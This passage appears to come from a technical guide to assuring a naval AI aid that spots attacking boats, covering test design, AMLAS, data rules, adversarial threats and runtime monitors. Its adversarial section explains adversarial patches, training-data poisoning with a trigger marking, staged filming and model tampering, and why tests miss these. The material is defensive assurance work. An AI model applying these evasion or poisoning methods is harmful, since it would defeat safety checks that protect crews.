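| Both, with each making the other worse | 25% | 37% |

The aid meets a 95 per cent target in glare and in high waves separately, but misses it when they occur together. This failure is plausible because the model may rely on different clues in each condition. In glare it might lose the hull's colour but still find the white wake, while in high waves it might lose the wake among the whitecaps but still detect the colour. When the conditions combine, it would lose both clues, and rough water also spreads the sun's reflection over more of the image. Real frames are less independent than the formula assumes, since a wave that hides the boat in one frame probably hides it in the next.

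Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible. In their worked example of a road-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues vary rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. With three or four settings for each, there are 1,728 combinations, and the data must include images of every viable one. The ship might have nine conditions with three settings each, which would produce 19,683 combinations. At 300 runs per combination, the number calculated earlier for a 1 per cent miss rate, the navy would need nearly six million runs.

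A standard design from experimental statistics covers all 324 pairs of settings in only 27 combinations. It would test glare and high waves together at least once, but would not guarantee a test of glare, high waves and a crowded harbour together. Sailors who know the port should therefore add the combinations that worry them. Paterson and colleagues similarly ask experts which combinations human drivers find hard, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. A few runs per combination can expose a gross failure, but they can't establish a low miss rate.

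Researchers have begun to build test data for mixed conditions. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, a baseline detector for each, and test sets that mix the weather. Unlike a sea trial, simulation lets testers vary the weather on demand.

### Recognition in unfamiliar places and weather

A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. The classifier's accuracy was 81 per cent on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. A single average would have hidden the low result. The researchers, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, link the variation to video quality.

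The experiment can't show which feature of the bad video caused the low scores, and images from the same video are too similar to count as independent tests. The classifier was a general-purpose model not specifically trained for the task. Its developers may have trained it on the same public videos, in which case even the better scores could overstate its accuracy.

The main aim of the study by Alblas and colleagues was to develop a tool that groups test images by their surroundings and has another AI model describe each group in five words, so that engineers can see where errors cluster. The tool picked out artificial disturbances added to photographs of dogs. With military vehicles, it grouped images by surroundings, but its descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers don't consider it ready to automate this analysis. A better version could help the navy find conditions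 that nobody thought to put in the ODD.

Liezenga and colleagues ran a larger test, comparing eight families of detectors trained on civilian images. The test used 3,316 frames from 80 videos of military and civilian vehicles and people, filmed at a French military site and a snowy test facility in Norway. Only the project's partners had access to the footage, so no public model could have trained on it. The detectors were scored on average precision, which summarises how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms, across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and the best in the test approached 30 per cent. The researchers concluded that training on military images remains crucial.

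Retraining the detectors on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground. A navy that adapts its aid to a new port could likewise lose performance at the old one, so it would have to test the aid at both.

The results don't isolate the effect of snow. All the French videos were shot from the air and all the Norwegian ones from the ground, so location, climate and viewpoint changed together. To measure the effect of one, a team would have to keep the others constant, for example by filming the same boats from the same mast on clear and rainy days.

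Even without snow, vehicle detectors trained in one region can perform poorly in another because roads, vehicles, lighting and camera angles differ. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to adapt detectors to new regions using weak supervision, which means cheaper and less detailed labels than usual. This raised average precision by 4 to 23 per cent compared with ordinary training on the original region. A team can therefore recover some of the loss, but only after collecting data from the new region.

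Which product is best can depend on the location. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, compared detectors on images like their training data and on images with different terrain, light and viewpoints. The detectors ranked differently on the two sets, and larger models were not consistently more robust to these changes. A navy that chose its supplier using a single test set could therefore pick the wrong one.

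An infrared camera would reduce the dependence on daylight, but the system's operating conditions would still need to be defined. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial differences within and between infrared drone datasets, which vary in sensor, altitude, weather and time of day.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside the model. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation. If the results of a stage are poor, the team may return to an earlier one.

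| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The ship's safety requirements; descriptions of the aid, the ship's systems and the waters | Safety requirements for the model |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the model; the same descriptions of systems and waters | Measurable targets for performance and robustness |
| 3. Data | The targets | Data requirements; separate development, internal test and verification data |
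| 4. Learning | The targets; development and internal test data | A chosen model; a log of decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The chosen model; the targets; verification data | Independent test results |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model; descriptions of the ship's hardware and systems | A log of assumptions; results of tests on the ship's equipment |

Scoping can go wrong before anyone trains a model. An attacker at 30 knots covers the last 1,000 metres in about 65 seconds. If the navy decided that this gave the officer enough time, but local boats reach 45 knots, she has only about 43 seconds and the alert may come too late. No later stage of AMLAS is designed to catch this error, because the method records as an assumption that the wider safety process identified the ship's safety requirements correctly.

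The requirements stage turns a demand about boats into targets for images, and a model can meet those targets without meeting the demand. For example, if 90 slow boats each appear in 600 frames and ten fast boats each appear in 60, a model that finds the slow boats in every frame and never finds the fast ones is right in 98.9 per cent of frames. It still misses one boat in ten, and the fast boats it misses leave the officer the least time to respond.

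For the data stage, suppose the navy filmed its mock attackers in the mornings and ordinary traffic in the afternoons. The model might learn to recognise morning light rather than the attackers, and would still score well on test images from the same filming.

During learning, developers train many candidate models and keep one that does well on the internal test. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true miss rate of 5 per cent and are each tested on the same 200 approaches. If their errors are unrelated, there is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one scores 98 per cent or better by luck, and the developers would probably choose it. Candidates tested on the same images tend to share errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

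The verification stage is partly meant to expose such luck, so AMLAS keeps the verification data away from the developers. On the ship project, this separation would be lost if the developers studied the errors, adjusted the model and ran the same images again, because after a few rounds they would effectively be using those images as training data.

Deployment may change the model or its input. Paterson and colleagues give the example of lighter software that stores the model's learned numbers less precisely. This can reduce performance, so the team repeats its verification tests on the final hardware. On the ship, a video link might halve the width of each image to save bandwidth, so a boat forty pixels wide would be only twenty pixels wide when it reached the model. The Ministry of Defence also requires teams to analyse and mitigate any differences between the test system and the operational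 one.

Hawkins and colleagues applied the whole process to their wildfire detector. In the internal test, the model missed fires in eight of 1,000 image tiles and raised no false alarms. Another organisation then collected verification images from places such as New Zealand, North Dakota and Tokyo. The model failed on every urban image, with many false detections. The team concluded that the model was unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should state this limit.

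The internal test may have missed the problem because of its labels. The study acknowledges that its source data might wrongly label intense heat in cities as fire. A model could learn that error, and an internal test with the same labels would then count the error as correct. The definition of a false alarm was also lenient. A false alarm counted only when the model's map of fire-free ground overlapped the labelled map by less than 99 per cent. On a tile of 48 by 48 pixels with no fire, the model could mark 23 pixels as burning, more than twice the area of the smallest fire the study classes as large, without registering a false alarm.

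The requirements stage also had a weakness. The team took its limit of 52 false alarms a month from an existing service's average for the whole United States, but applied it to Oregon alone. The case study therefore shows that AMLAS can expose a bad model, but that a team can follow it and still set a poor target. Two of the study's four authors helped create AMLAS. The deployment tests used simulation because the detector had not yet flown.

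Paterson and colleagues acknowledge other limits. AMLAS mainly suits supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and they consider it an open question how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective. AMLAS also covers only the machine learning component, so the ship's sponsors would need a wider method for the officer, the display and the procedures.

### Tests for the data

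JSP 936 is more specific about data than about most things. It requires the high-level requirements to describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data. For the ship, that means stating how many images should show glare, crowded water or each type of boat. Teams should then demonstrate that the data have four properties:

- **Relevant:** the data suit the intended behaviour in the ODD. Pictures of yachts in a marina would add little.
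- **Complete:** they cover the range of possible inputs and reflect real-world distributions. A summer's filming would leave out winter light.
- **Balanced:** the model has enough examples of each class to learn it, including rare ones such as attackers.
- **Accurate:** the labels and outlines are right, and the images come from sensors like the ship's own.

Completeness and balance conflict, because a data set with enough attackers no longer reflects real traffic. The ship project can resolve this by using one set for verification and another to estimate how often the aid will fail in service. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, and they don't require it to be balanced or complete. For the failure estimate, the navy needs data drawn from traffic as it normally occurs.

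The directive requires separate training, test and verification data. Developers use the test data to decide when training is sufficient, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the result. The directive recommends, but does not require, that this team also collect its data separately where possible. Separate collection matters a great deal for video, because if a team shuffles the frames of one film and splits them into three sets, nearly identical pictures of the same boat will end up in all three. The sets would formally be separate, but the verification score would mostly measure what the model had memorised. At a minimum, the ship's sponsors should keep all footage of a given boat, and all footage from a given day, in a single set.

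Some rules about coverage are compulsory. Verification and validation must extend across the ODD, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, which are unusual but possible situations. With a visibility limit of 5 kilometres, the navy might test at 6, 5 and 4 kilometres. Teams must also demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the ODD. For the ship's aid, a blank screen in fog would be unsafe if the officer took it to mean that no threats were near. (How the aid could detect that fog has arrived is a matter for the controls around the model.)

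Part 1 does not set a minimum number of images or percentage of coverage. A single figure would make little sense for everything from logistics software to guns, but without one, each project team decides how much is enough and has an interest in finding its own data sufficient. The sponsors should therefore set the coverage they need before they collect the images, and explain any remaining gaps.

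### Synthetic data and simulation

Some gaps will be hard to fill with real images. Heavy rain may be rare at the port, and navies will not stage collisions to collect images. In their worked example, Paterson and colleagues have too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones.

The Ministry of Defence advises teams to validate synthetic data from the AI's perspective, because a model can respond to different features from those a person notices. If software draws white streaks over clear pictures of boats, people would recognise rain, and the model might learn to ignore the streaks. But real rain also lowers contrast, flattens the light and leaves drops on the lens, so the model could still fail in a downpour. The navy can check this wherever it has some real examples. If the model misses 5 per cent of boats in synthetic rain and 15 per cent in comparable real rain, the synthetic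 images are too easy to support a claim about how well the model works in real rain.

Artificial fog raises a further difficulty, which is connecting a setting in the software to the weather outside. Paterson and colleagues describe a test that increases the fog in an image until the model no longer meets its target. In their illustrative plot, the road-sign detector fails once the fog level passes 0.5. Suppose the ship's aid has the same limit, and that the level represents the share of a boat's contrast that the fog removes. Meteorologists commonly define visibility, *V*, as the distance at which 5 per cent of contrast remains. At a distance *d*:

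```
contrast remaining = 0.05^(d / V)

limit of 0.5 at V = 5 km:   d = 5 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.05) = 1.16 km
limit of 0.5 at V = 4 km:   d = 4 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.05) = 0.93 km
```

In visibility of 5 kilometres, the aid would recognise a boat at about 1,160 metres, only ten seconds before a 30-knot attacker reached the 1,000-metre line. In visibility of 4 kilometres, it would recognise the boat too late. The limit in the ODD is therefore about right, but it has almost no margin, and a lookout's estimate of visibility could easily be wrong by a kilometre. The calculation also shows that a uniform layer of artificial fog is misleading, because real fog removes 45 per cent of a boat's contrast at one kilometre and 83 per cent at three.

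Mathematical proof can strengthen this kind of test. For some models, engineers can prove that no amount of simulated fog below a certain level will change the classification of any image in the verification set. The proof covers every intermediate fog level, which sampling can't do. But it applies only to those images and that model of fog, and Paterson and colleagues note that the techniques cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

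Simulation is most useful for finding failures. If the aid misses boats in simulated glare and waves, the navy knows which combination to try at sea, even if the simulated waves are crude. A pass is weaker evidence, because the simulator may have left out whatever would cause a failure at sea. The sponsors can use simulation to search thousands of combinations, then use their limited sea time to test the worst ones and a random sample of the rest, to check whether the aid also passes at sea where it passed in simulation.

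## Deception by an adversary and tampering before delivery

Random sampling can fairly estimate how often bad weather will make the ship's aid fail, because the weather does not respond to the aid's weaknesses. But an attacker can look for the conditions in which the aid fails and approach in those conditions.

Suppose the aid misses one attacking boat in 10,000 random trials, because of an unusual arrangement of crew and cargo that came up once. With ten attackers a season, the navy would expect one such miss in 1,000 seasons. Now suppose that a share *k* of attackers know about the arrangement and can copy it, and that it works every time:

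```
miss rate = (1 − k) × 0.0001 + k × 1
```

If one attacker in ten knows the method, the miss rate is about 10 per cent, or one boat a season. That rate depends almost entirely on *k*, which no test of the model can measure, and barely on the trial result. Attackers can also repeat the method against every ship with the same model, or save it for when a miss would do the most harm, such as during a change of watch.

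A good score under normal conditions is only weak evidence that a model will withstand an adversary, but a bad score does count against it, because a model that often misses boats in light haze will do no better against someone who waits for haze. *White paper* (2026), a paper on moving civilian research into defence, therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that validation under normal conditions gives "no evidence" of how a model behaves once an adversary is present.

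An enemy can interfere in four ways, and each calls for different evidence:

| Problem | What the enemy changes | What he needs | Does it also fool a sailor with binoculars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage and decoys | The boats or their behaviour | Paint, costumes, willing skippers | Yes, if done well |
| Misleading inputs | The boat's appearance, to exploit the model | Usually some knowledge of the model or a similar one | Usually not |
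| Corrupted training data | The examples the model learns from | A way into the data, or into the scenes that people film | No |
| Compromised components | The model or the software around it | A way into a supplier or the ship's network | No |

### Camouflage and decoys

Attackers at sea already use disguise. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of shore cameras that watch for uncrewed attack boats, cites attacks in the Red Sea in which Yemen's Houthi movement used fishing boats as camouflage. Some boats carried dummies that could make them look crewed.

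A model that labels a disguised boat "small open motorboat" has made no recognition error, and more training images would not help. The sponsors therefore need evidence about the whole watch. They could have crews disguise some of their boats without telling the officer which ones, then compare how many of these she stops with and without the aid. She might stop fewer with it if she takes the lack of an alert as reassurance.

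Disguise also weakens the protection that lookouts add. If it fools them for the same reason it fools the camera, they will tend to miss the same boats as the aid, much as a second copy of the aid would.

An attacker can use decoys to exploit false alarms instead of misses. Suppose he pays 19 skippers to race towards the ship with him, and the aid correctly marks all 20 boats as fast and approaching. At 30 knots they cover three kilometres in about 194 seconds. If the officer needs a minute to check each boat and has no reason to start with any particular one, she can check three in that time, with a 15 per cent chance that the attacker is among them. Even though the model made no mistakes, the ship is probably lost unless she treats the whole group as hostile, which would endanger 19 crews.

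The example ODD for the aid excludes deliberate deception, but the navy must still address it under JSP 936. The Ministry of Defence requires assurance of how the AI behaves wherever it can reasonably be expected to leave the ODD, and notes that adversaries may cause this. Disguised boats are to be expected off a hostile coast, so the assurance case has to cover what happens when one arrives.

### Inputs made to mislead a model

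An image model may rely on textures that people ignore, so a suitable pattern can sharply lower the model's score while a sailor still sees an obvious boat. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a risk annex by a working group, calls this an evasion attack and describes it as a small change that leaves the input looking normal to a human. That description is too narrow for the ship, because the patterns researchers test outdoors are often large and conspicuous. It also makes human lookouts seem less useful against these attacks than they probably are.

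Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns on three vehicles outdoors. They filmed a street from about 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at about 60 metres. The patterns reduced the vehicle detector's average confidence by about 25% to 80%, depending on the set-up.

Those ratios can't be converted into success rates without more information. Suppose a detector has a confidence of 0.9 in an unmarked vehicle and reports anything above 0.5. A ratio of 0.20 reduces its confidence to 0.18, so it misses the vehicle, while a ratio of 0.75 leaves 0.68, which is enough to report it. For ratios in between, the result can depend on how confidence varies from frame to frame, which the average doesn't show. With a ratio of 0.5, confidence might be 0.45 in every frame, and the detector would never report the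 vehicle. Or it might be 0.9 in half the frames and zero in the rest. A system that needs two detections in five frames would then still raise an alert 81 per cent of the time, if the frames were independent.

Woo and Lee also tested only one detector, an older design called YOLOv3, and gave the attacker full knowledge of it. Their 7,351 frames amount to about five minutes of video. The outdoor ratios compare patterned vehicles with bare ones, so they include any effect a large printed sheet would have regardless of its pattern. In Woo and Lee's edited images, control patches cut the detector's confidence by 16 to 29 per cent under normal test conditions.

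A smaller road test separates these two effects better. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers used a phone inside a car moving at about 7 kilometres an hour to film a pedestrian. The detector found the person with more than 0.9 confidence when the paper was blank, but missed them when the paper carried the pattern. The researchers acknowledge they could not strictly control every condition. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a more systematic test, with 20 runs at each combination of distance and angle, and claims high success rates. Even 20 successes in 20 runs would be consistent with a true success rate of 86 per cent.

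Together these tests are good evidence that misleading inputs can work in the physical world as well as digitally. They are much weaker evidence about a boat at three kilometres, where each pixel covers about 25 centimetres of hull and haze removes much of the contrast.

### Why edited images are weak evidence

In most studies of these attacks, researchers use software to add the pattern to an image. The software puts it in exactly the right place, with the right colours and no creases, shadows or spray. These conditions are not guaranteed outdoors, so an attack that works on edited images may fail in the field.

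Which attack is strongest can also change between edited images and the real street. Woo and Lee compared two arrangements of their patterns. On edited images, the first cut the detector's confidence by 86 per cent and the second by 73 per cent. On the street, the first cut it by only 57 and 25 per cent in its two tests, while the second always cut it by at least 66 per cent. They suggest that the first depended on a precise alignment that small errors and changes of viewpoint disturbed. A team that used only edited images to decide which attack to defend against would have prepared for the one that was weaker on the street.

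The closest published evidence to the ship example is also digital. Reifschneider added patterns to shore-camera images of uncrewed boats and varied how much the attacker knew about the detector:

| Attacker's knowledge | Attempts that hid a boat the detector had found |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 18–23% |
| A model of the same family but a different size | 18–29% |
| Only a model of a different design | 5–8% |

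The attacker's knowledge appears to matter, though each rate comes from only 33 to 37 images. The 18 per cent figure is six boats in 33, with a confidence interval from about 9 to 34 per cent. The detectors missed between 4 and 9 per cent of these boats without any pattern, so an attacker who knew only a different detector design added roughly as many misses as the detectors made on their own. Severe glare and spray raised the patterns' success rate by up to 22 percentage points, so a test in calm, clear conditions could miss the worst case.

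None of 420 attempts made the detector relabel a hostile boat as a harmless one. If the attempts were independent, this result would put the true success rate below about 0.7 per cent. But the attempts reused a few dozen images, and if only 35 results were independent, the upper limit would be about 8 per cent. Neither limit applies to a different method of attack. Reifschneider cites an earlier team that changed a detector's label from car to bus in over 90 per cent of attempts, both digitally and physically, and he accepts that his own result does not rule out relabelling at sea.

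An average success rate may also understate the danger. If a pattern hides a boat in 6 per cent of images, an attacker who can find out what conditions those images share will wait for those conditions.

### Corrupted training data

An enemy who can influence the training data can sabotage the system before the navy receives it. In a poisoning attack, the enemy adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something false, such as that boats with a certain marking are harmless. The model may behave normally with all other boats.

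Ordinary tests are unlikely to detect this. Suppose one innocent boat in 100,000 carries the marking. A verification set of 5,000 randomly chosen boats has about a 5 per cent chance of containing even one, and misclassifying it would hardly change the score. Verification data from another source would not share the corrupted labels, but they would still contain too few marked boats.

The history of the data is therefore security evidence. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to assure and record the provenance of data from collection until the AI takes it in, partly to ensure that an adversary has not introduced vulnerabilities. This applies to both the ministry's own data and third-party data. For the ship's images, the record would name who filmed each one, who labelled it and who changed it later. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, would show whether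 anyone had altered the file since the code was computed.

Even a perfect record can't show whether an enemy staged what the camera saw. Suppose the navy films the port for six weeks and labels everything it sees as ordinary traffic. An enemy who knows this could sail his attack boats past the camera every morning. Nobody would have tampered with a file, and every fingerprint would match, but the model would learn to treat those boats as ordinary traffic. To guard against this, the sponsors need someone with local knowledge to question the labels, and they should limit how many people know when the filming takes place.

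Provenance is hardest to establish for data that the project never handled. Developers often start from a model that somebody else has trained on a huge general collection of images (pre-training), then adapt it to boats. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden flaws in AI models, recommends government-led attack exercises but acknowledges uncertainty about how to run one for poisoned pre-training data. JSP 936 requires provenance for all training data, yet recognises that most developers use commercial and open-source tools and data, which nobody can assure to the same degree as bespoke software. In those cases suppliers must argue convincingly that the third-party software has not undermined confidence in the AI. For the ship's aid, an honest assurance case would list the original training data as an unresolved weakness unless the supplier can show where the data came from.

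### Compromised models and software

Tampering can also happen after training. Someone could replace the model file in an update, or alter the library that prepares the video. An intruder who raised the alert threshold from 0.70 to 0.99 would suppress most alerts without changing the model. The published test results would still be accurate for the model, but the officer could no longer rely on them.

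Fingerprints are useful here too. If the verification team records the fingerprint of the complete software and settings it tested, the crew can check that the ship is running the same version. But when the supplier delivers a model that is already compromised, the team will test the compromised model, and the fingerprints will match. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires the security analysis to start early, and recommends that it include the development environment, the supply chain and the data chain. (What a contract should require of suppliers is a separate matter.)

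The European Defence Agency uses the term "oracle attacks" for both substituting a model and querying it to learn how it works. According to the annex, both can let an enemy degrade performance "at a chosen point in time", but they require different protection. Fingerprints can reveal a substituted model, but they cannot stop an enemy from buying the same commercial product and studying it, which would provide the kind of knowledge that made Reifschneider's attacks more successful.

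### Testing by people who play the enemy

SABER, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), aims to build a red team for battlefield AI, meaning a group that plays the enemy and tries to defeat the system. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of such systems as "largely unknown", because nobody has demonstrated attacks on them in operational settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratory conditions, where researchers had complete control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

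The plan covers about two years. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes nine months of exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, followed by a similar stage with drones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about its targets, to show how much access matters, and must consider effects on several sensors. The ship's sponsors could copy this sound design. But as of early October 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results, so nobody can cite the programme as evidence that a system resists attack.

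Cooper (2024), in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*, reports on an earlier trial, in late 2023, in which Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic vehicles. This report gives no success rates either.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook the systems around them. They are writing about generative AI, but SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, made a similar point about military AI to SIGNAL Media, listing the sensors, the data links and the environment as points of attack. On the ship, an enemy might leave the camera alone and jam the radio, so that no boat would answer the officer's call. If she didn't realise the radio was jammed, she might treat the silence as a warning sign,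 as she reasonably would on a normal day, and suspect every fisherman the aid had marked.

The team's mix of skills matters for the same reason. *AI Integrity* notes that cybersecurity teams usually don't know how to attack models, while specialists in those attacks may not know how a hostile state operates. For the ship, the team should also include someone who knows how local boats look and behave.

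### The claim "robust to attack"

A supplier's claim that an aid is "robust to attack" has no definite meaning unless it specifies which attacks and which attacker. The same version of an aid might resist a smuggler using paint but fail against a state that has stolen the model. The European Defence Agency therefore tells developers to specify the adversarial threat model, meaning what the enemy wants, knows and can do.

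A testable claim would read more like this, with invented figures: "The officer using the aid challenges at least 90 per cent of attacking boats before they come within 1,000 metres, provided that the attacker has watched the ship for a month, can repaint boats and hire up to three others, and has no copy of the model or access to the ship's network." The enemy won't respect these limits, but stating them lets intelligence officers dispute each one. If they learn that he has bought a copy of the model, it will be clear that the claim no longer applies.

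Even against the stated attacker, a passed red-team test cannot prove that no weakness exists. Suppose there are 10,000 possible disguises and ten of them defeat the aid. The chance that a team trying 300 at random finds none of the ten is:

```
(1 − 300 / 10,000)^10  =  0.97^10  =  74%
```

So the most likely result is a clean pass. An enemy who tries 3,000 has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one, and needs only one. Skilled testers and skilled enemies both do better than random choice. The earlier rule that 300 runs without a miss imply a miss rate below about 1 per cent doesn't help, because it holds only if future attackers choose their methods in the same proportions as the testers did.

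The test is still worth running because one successful attack disproves the claim, and repeated failure by capable people with plenty of time shows that the weaknesses are at least hard to find. How hard they are shown to be depends on the red team's effort, so a report that the team "found nothing" should state how long it worked, what it knew and how many methods it tried.

Fixing the weaknesses the team finds can create new problems. The European Defence Agency warns that no single defence covers every vulnerability and that defences may reduce a model's general performance. Suppose a defence cuts the miss rate for attackers using misleading patterns from 20 to 10 per cent but raises it for all other attackers from 5 to 7 per cent. The aid would then miss fewer attackers overall only if more than one in six used such a pattern. The sponsors would have to rerun their ordinary tests as well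 as the attacks, and they would again need an estimate of how many attackers are likely to use these patterns.

### What the assurance case should record

For the ship, the security part of the case might contain these entries:

| Entry | Invented example | JSP 936 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed enemy | Can watch the port, repaint boats and hire three others; has no copy of the model and no network access | 79, 193 |
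| Tests | 60 disguised approaches, 40 with misleading patterns and a two-week attempt to alter the software, with every result | 197, 209 |
| Data provenance | Who filmed, labelled and changed each image; the team removed the 4 per cent of images with no such record | 161, 196, 202 |
| Remaining weaknesses | Good disguises defeat the camera; nobody could check the original model's training data | 81 |
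| People told | The risk owner, by name and date, and the watch officers | 81 |

The paragraphs in the table differ in how binding they are. Teams must analyse threats and put protection in place, and their security analysis must include misleading inputs and poisoned data. They should reduce the system's exposure to attack as far as is reasonably practicable, and should consider how the people and things around it might behave in hostile conditions. None of the paragraphs specifically requires a red-team test, so a project could satisfy much of their wording with documents alone, but a careful reviewer would still ask for the tests.

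The directive requires teams to tell the risk owner about all remaining known vulnerabilities. Limiting this to known vulnerabilities gives teams a reason not to look very hard, since a team that ran no attacks would have a short list. The risk owner therefore needs to see both the list and how much testing the team did to produce it.

A detailed list would also be valuable to an enemy, so the sponsors have good reason to restrict it. But the watch officer can't compensate for a weakness she has never heard of. The sponsors can withhold which pattern hides a boat and how the testers found it, but she needs to know that a boat can be in plain sight with no outline around it on her screen, and that on a hostile coast someone may have caused this deliberately.

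## Controls around the model

An officer who knows that the model can fail to outline an approaching boat on her screen still needs another way to detect it in time. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires AI components to be designed to guard against the failures identified in the hazard analysis. It also asks teams to consider protections in the wider system as well as in the model. On the ship, these might be a lookout, a radar check or a warning that the camera image is no longer clear enough.

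### Working back from harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can help a team choose protections. Analysts start from the harm and work back to its causes. A team could instead list everything that might go wrong inside the model and work out where each fault leads.

Analysts first name a loss, such as the death of sailors in an attack. Then they name a hazard, a situation that can lead to the loss, which here is an attacking boat within 1,000 metres that the officer hasn't noticed. Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs whom and what information comes back. On the ship, the camera feeds the model, the model's alerts reach the officer, and she hails boats and gives orders to the crew.

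The analysts then look for unsafe control actions in this structure. Somebody may fail to act when action is needed, act when it does harm, act at the wrong moment, or stop too soon or carry on too long. In this case the officer doesn't hail the attacking boat. Finally, the analysts ask what could lead a competent officer to do that, and write a required control for each cause:

| Why the officer does not hail the boat | Control required |
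|---|---|
| A low sun hides the boat from the camera | The display shades the glare, and a lookout watches that sector |
| The video has frozen | A separate timer sounds an alarm if no new frame arrives within two seconds |
| Twelve boats have outlines at once | The display ranks them by the time left before they reach 1,000 metres |
| She takes a blank screen in fog to mean that no boats are near | The display shows how far out the aid can currently recognise a boat |

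In the fog example, no part is broken. The camera films the fog, the model finds no boats in it, and the screen accurately shows no outlines. A team that looked only for faulty components would find nothing to fix.

The team has to repeat the analysis for the opposite loss, in which the crew fires on fishermen, because a control that helps prevent one loss can make another more likely. For example, a tone that continues until the officer acts would make an attacker harder to overlook, but it would also pressure her to act against harmless boats.

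The method's security variant, STPA-Sec, adds deliberate attacks to the possible causes. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so one protection may prevent both. The timer would detect a frozen picture whether a loose cable or an intruder had caused it. An intruder who replayed yesterday's video would go undetected, so the separate search for attacks is useful.

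Walsh and his colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, tried the method in a wargame about a group of drones guarding a base's perimeter under one human operator. The defenders used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose protections, while the attackers used a modified version with incomplete knowledge of the system. The attackers devised 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and ten succeeded at least partly. Both teams named the same four losses, but the defenders overlooked one hazard, that a drone might become uncontrollable.

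One exercise with no comparison group is weak evidence for Walsh and colleagues' conclusion that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, especially since more than half of the attacks were surprises. The exercise is better evidence for having a second team challenge the first team's analysis. Its success counts are also not measured rates, because at least one attack's outcome still had to be determined by practical testing.

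### The controls compared

The ship's sponsors could combine several controls, each with its own weakness:

| Control | What it observes | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Visibility, glare, sharpness of the image | Warns that conditions no longer suit the model | The fog is out where the boats are, not at the ship |
| Output monitor | The model's results and their timing | Flags impossible or missing results | The wrong answer is a plausible one |
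| Abstention | The model's confidence | Leaves a boat unclassified | The model is confident and wrong |
| Second sensor | The same boat, by other means | Confirms an alert or lowers its priority | One cause misleads both sensors |
| Limits on use | Place, time and requested function | Blocks use outside the approval | The attacker comes when the aid is off |
| Manual override | Whatever the officer can see and hear | Lets her cancel a mark or add one | She notices too late |
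| Fallback | A warning from any monitor | Hands the watch to lookouts | They are not on deck |

The input and output monitors are runtime monitors, separate components that check during use whether the crew can rely on the model's inputs or outputs. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor the AI's performance, and to monitor the operating environment often enough to ensure that the system stays within its ODD, but it does not require any particular device.

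### What runtime monitors can detect

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe three kinds of check, or guard, in safety argument templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl.

An environment guard checks whether conditions suit the model. On the ship, it could be a visibility meter that warns the officer about haze. According to the earlier fog calculation, the aid recognises a boat at 1,000 metres only if visibility is at least 4.3 kilometres. If the meter can read 20 per cent too high, it must warn the officer at any reading below about 5.2 kilometres.

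A health guard checks for signs that the model's answer is unstable. One technique makes small changes to the image, concentrating on the features that matter most to the result, and counts how often the answer stays the same. If the aid labels a boat a threat but repeats that label for only 31 of 50 altered copies, its confidence by this measure is 62 per cent, and the display could mark the label as doubtful. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this technique can't serve as an environment guard, because a model may give the same wrong answer about an unfamiliar object every time, such as treating a jet ski as a wave in all 50 copies.

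Developers can also train a network to output a confidence value with each prediction. During training, the software moves the prediction towards the right answer before scoring it, and moves it further when the confidence value is low. Low values carry a penalty, so the network learns to output them mainly where its prediction is likely to be wrong. The confidence value can work as an environment guard, but it isn't a probability, so the team has to test which value should trigger a warning and repeat the test after every change to the model.

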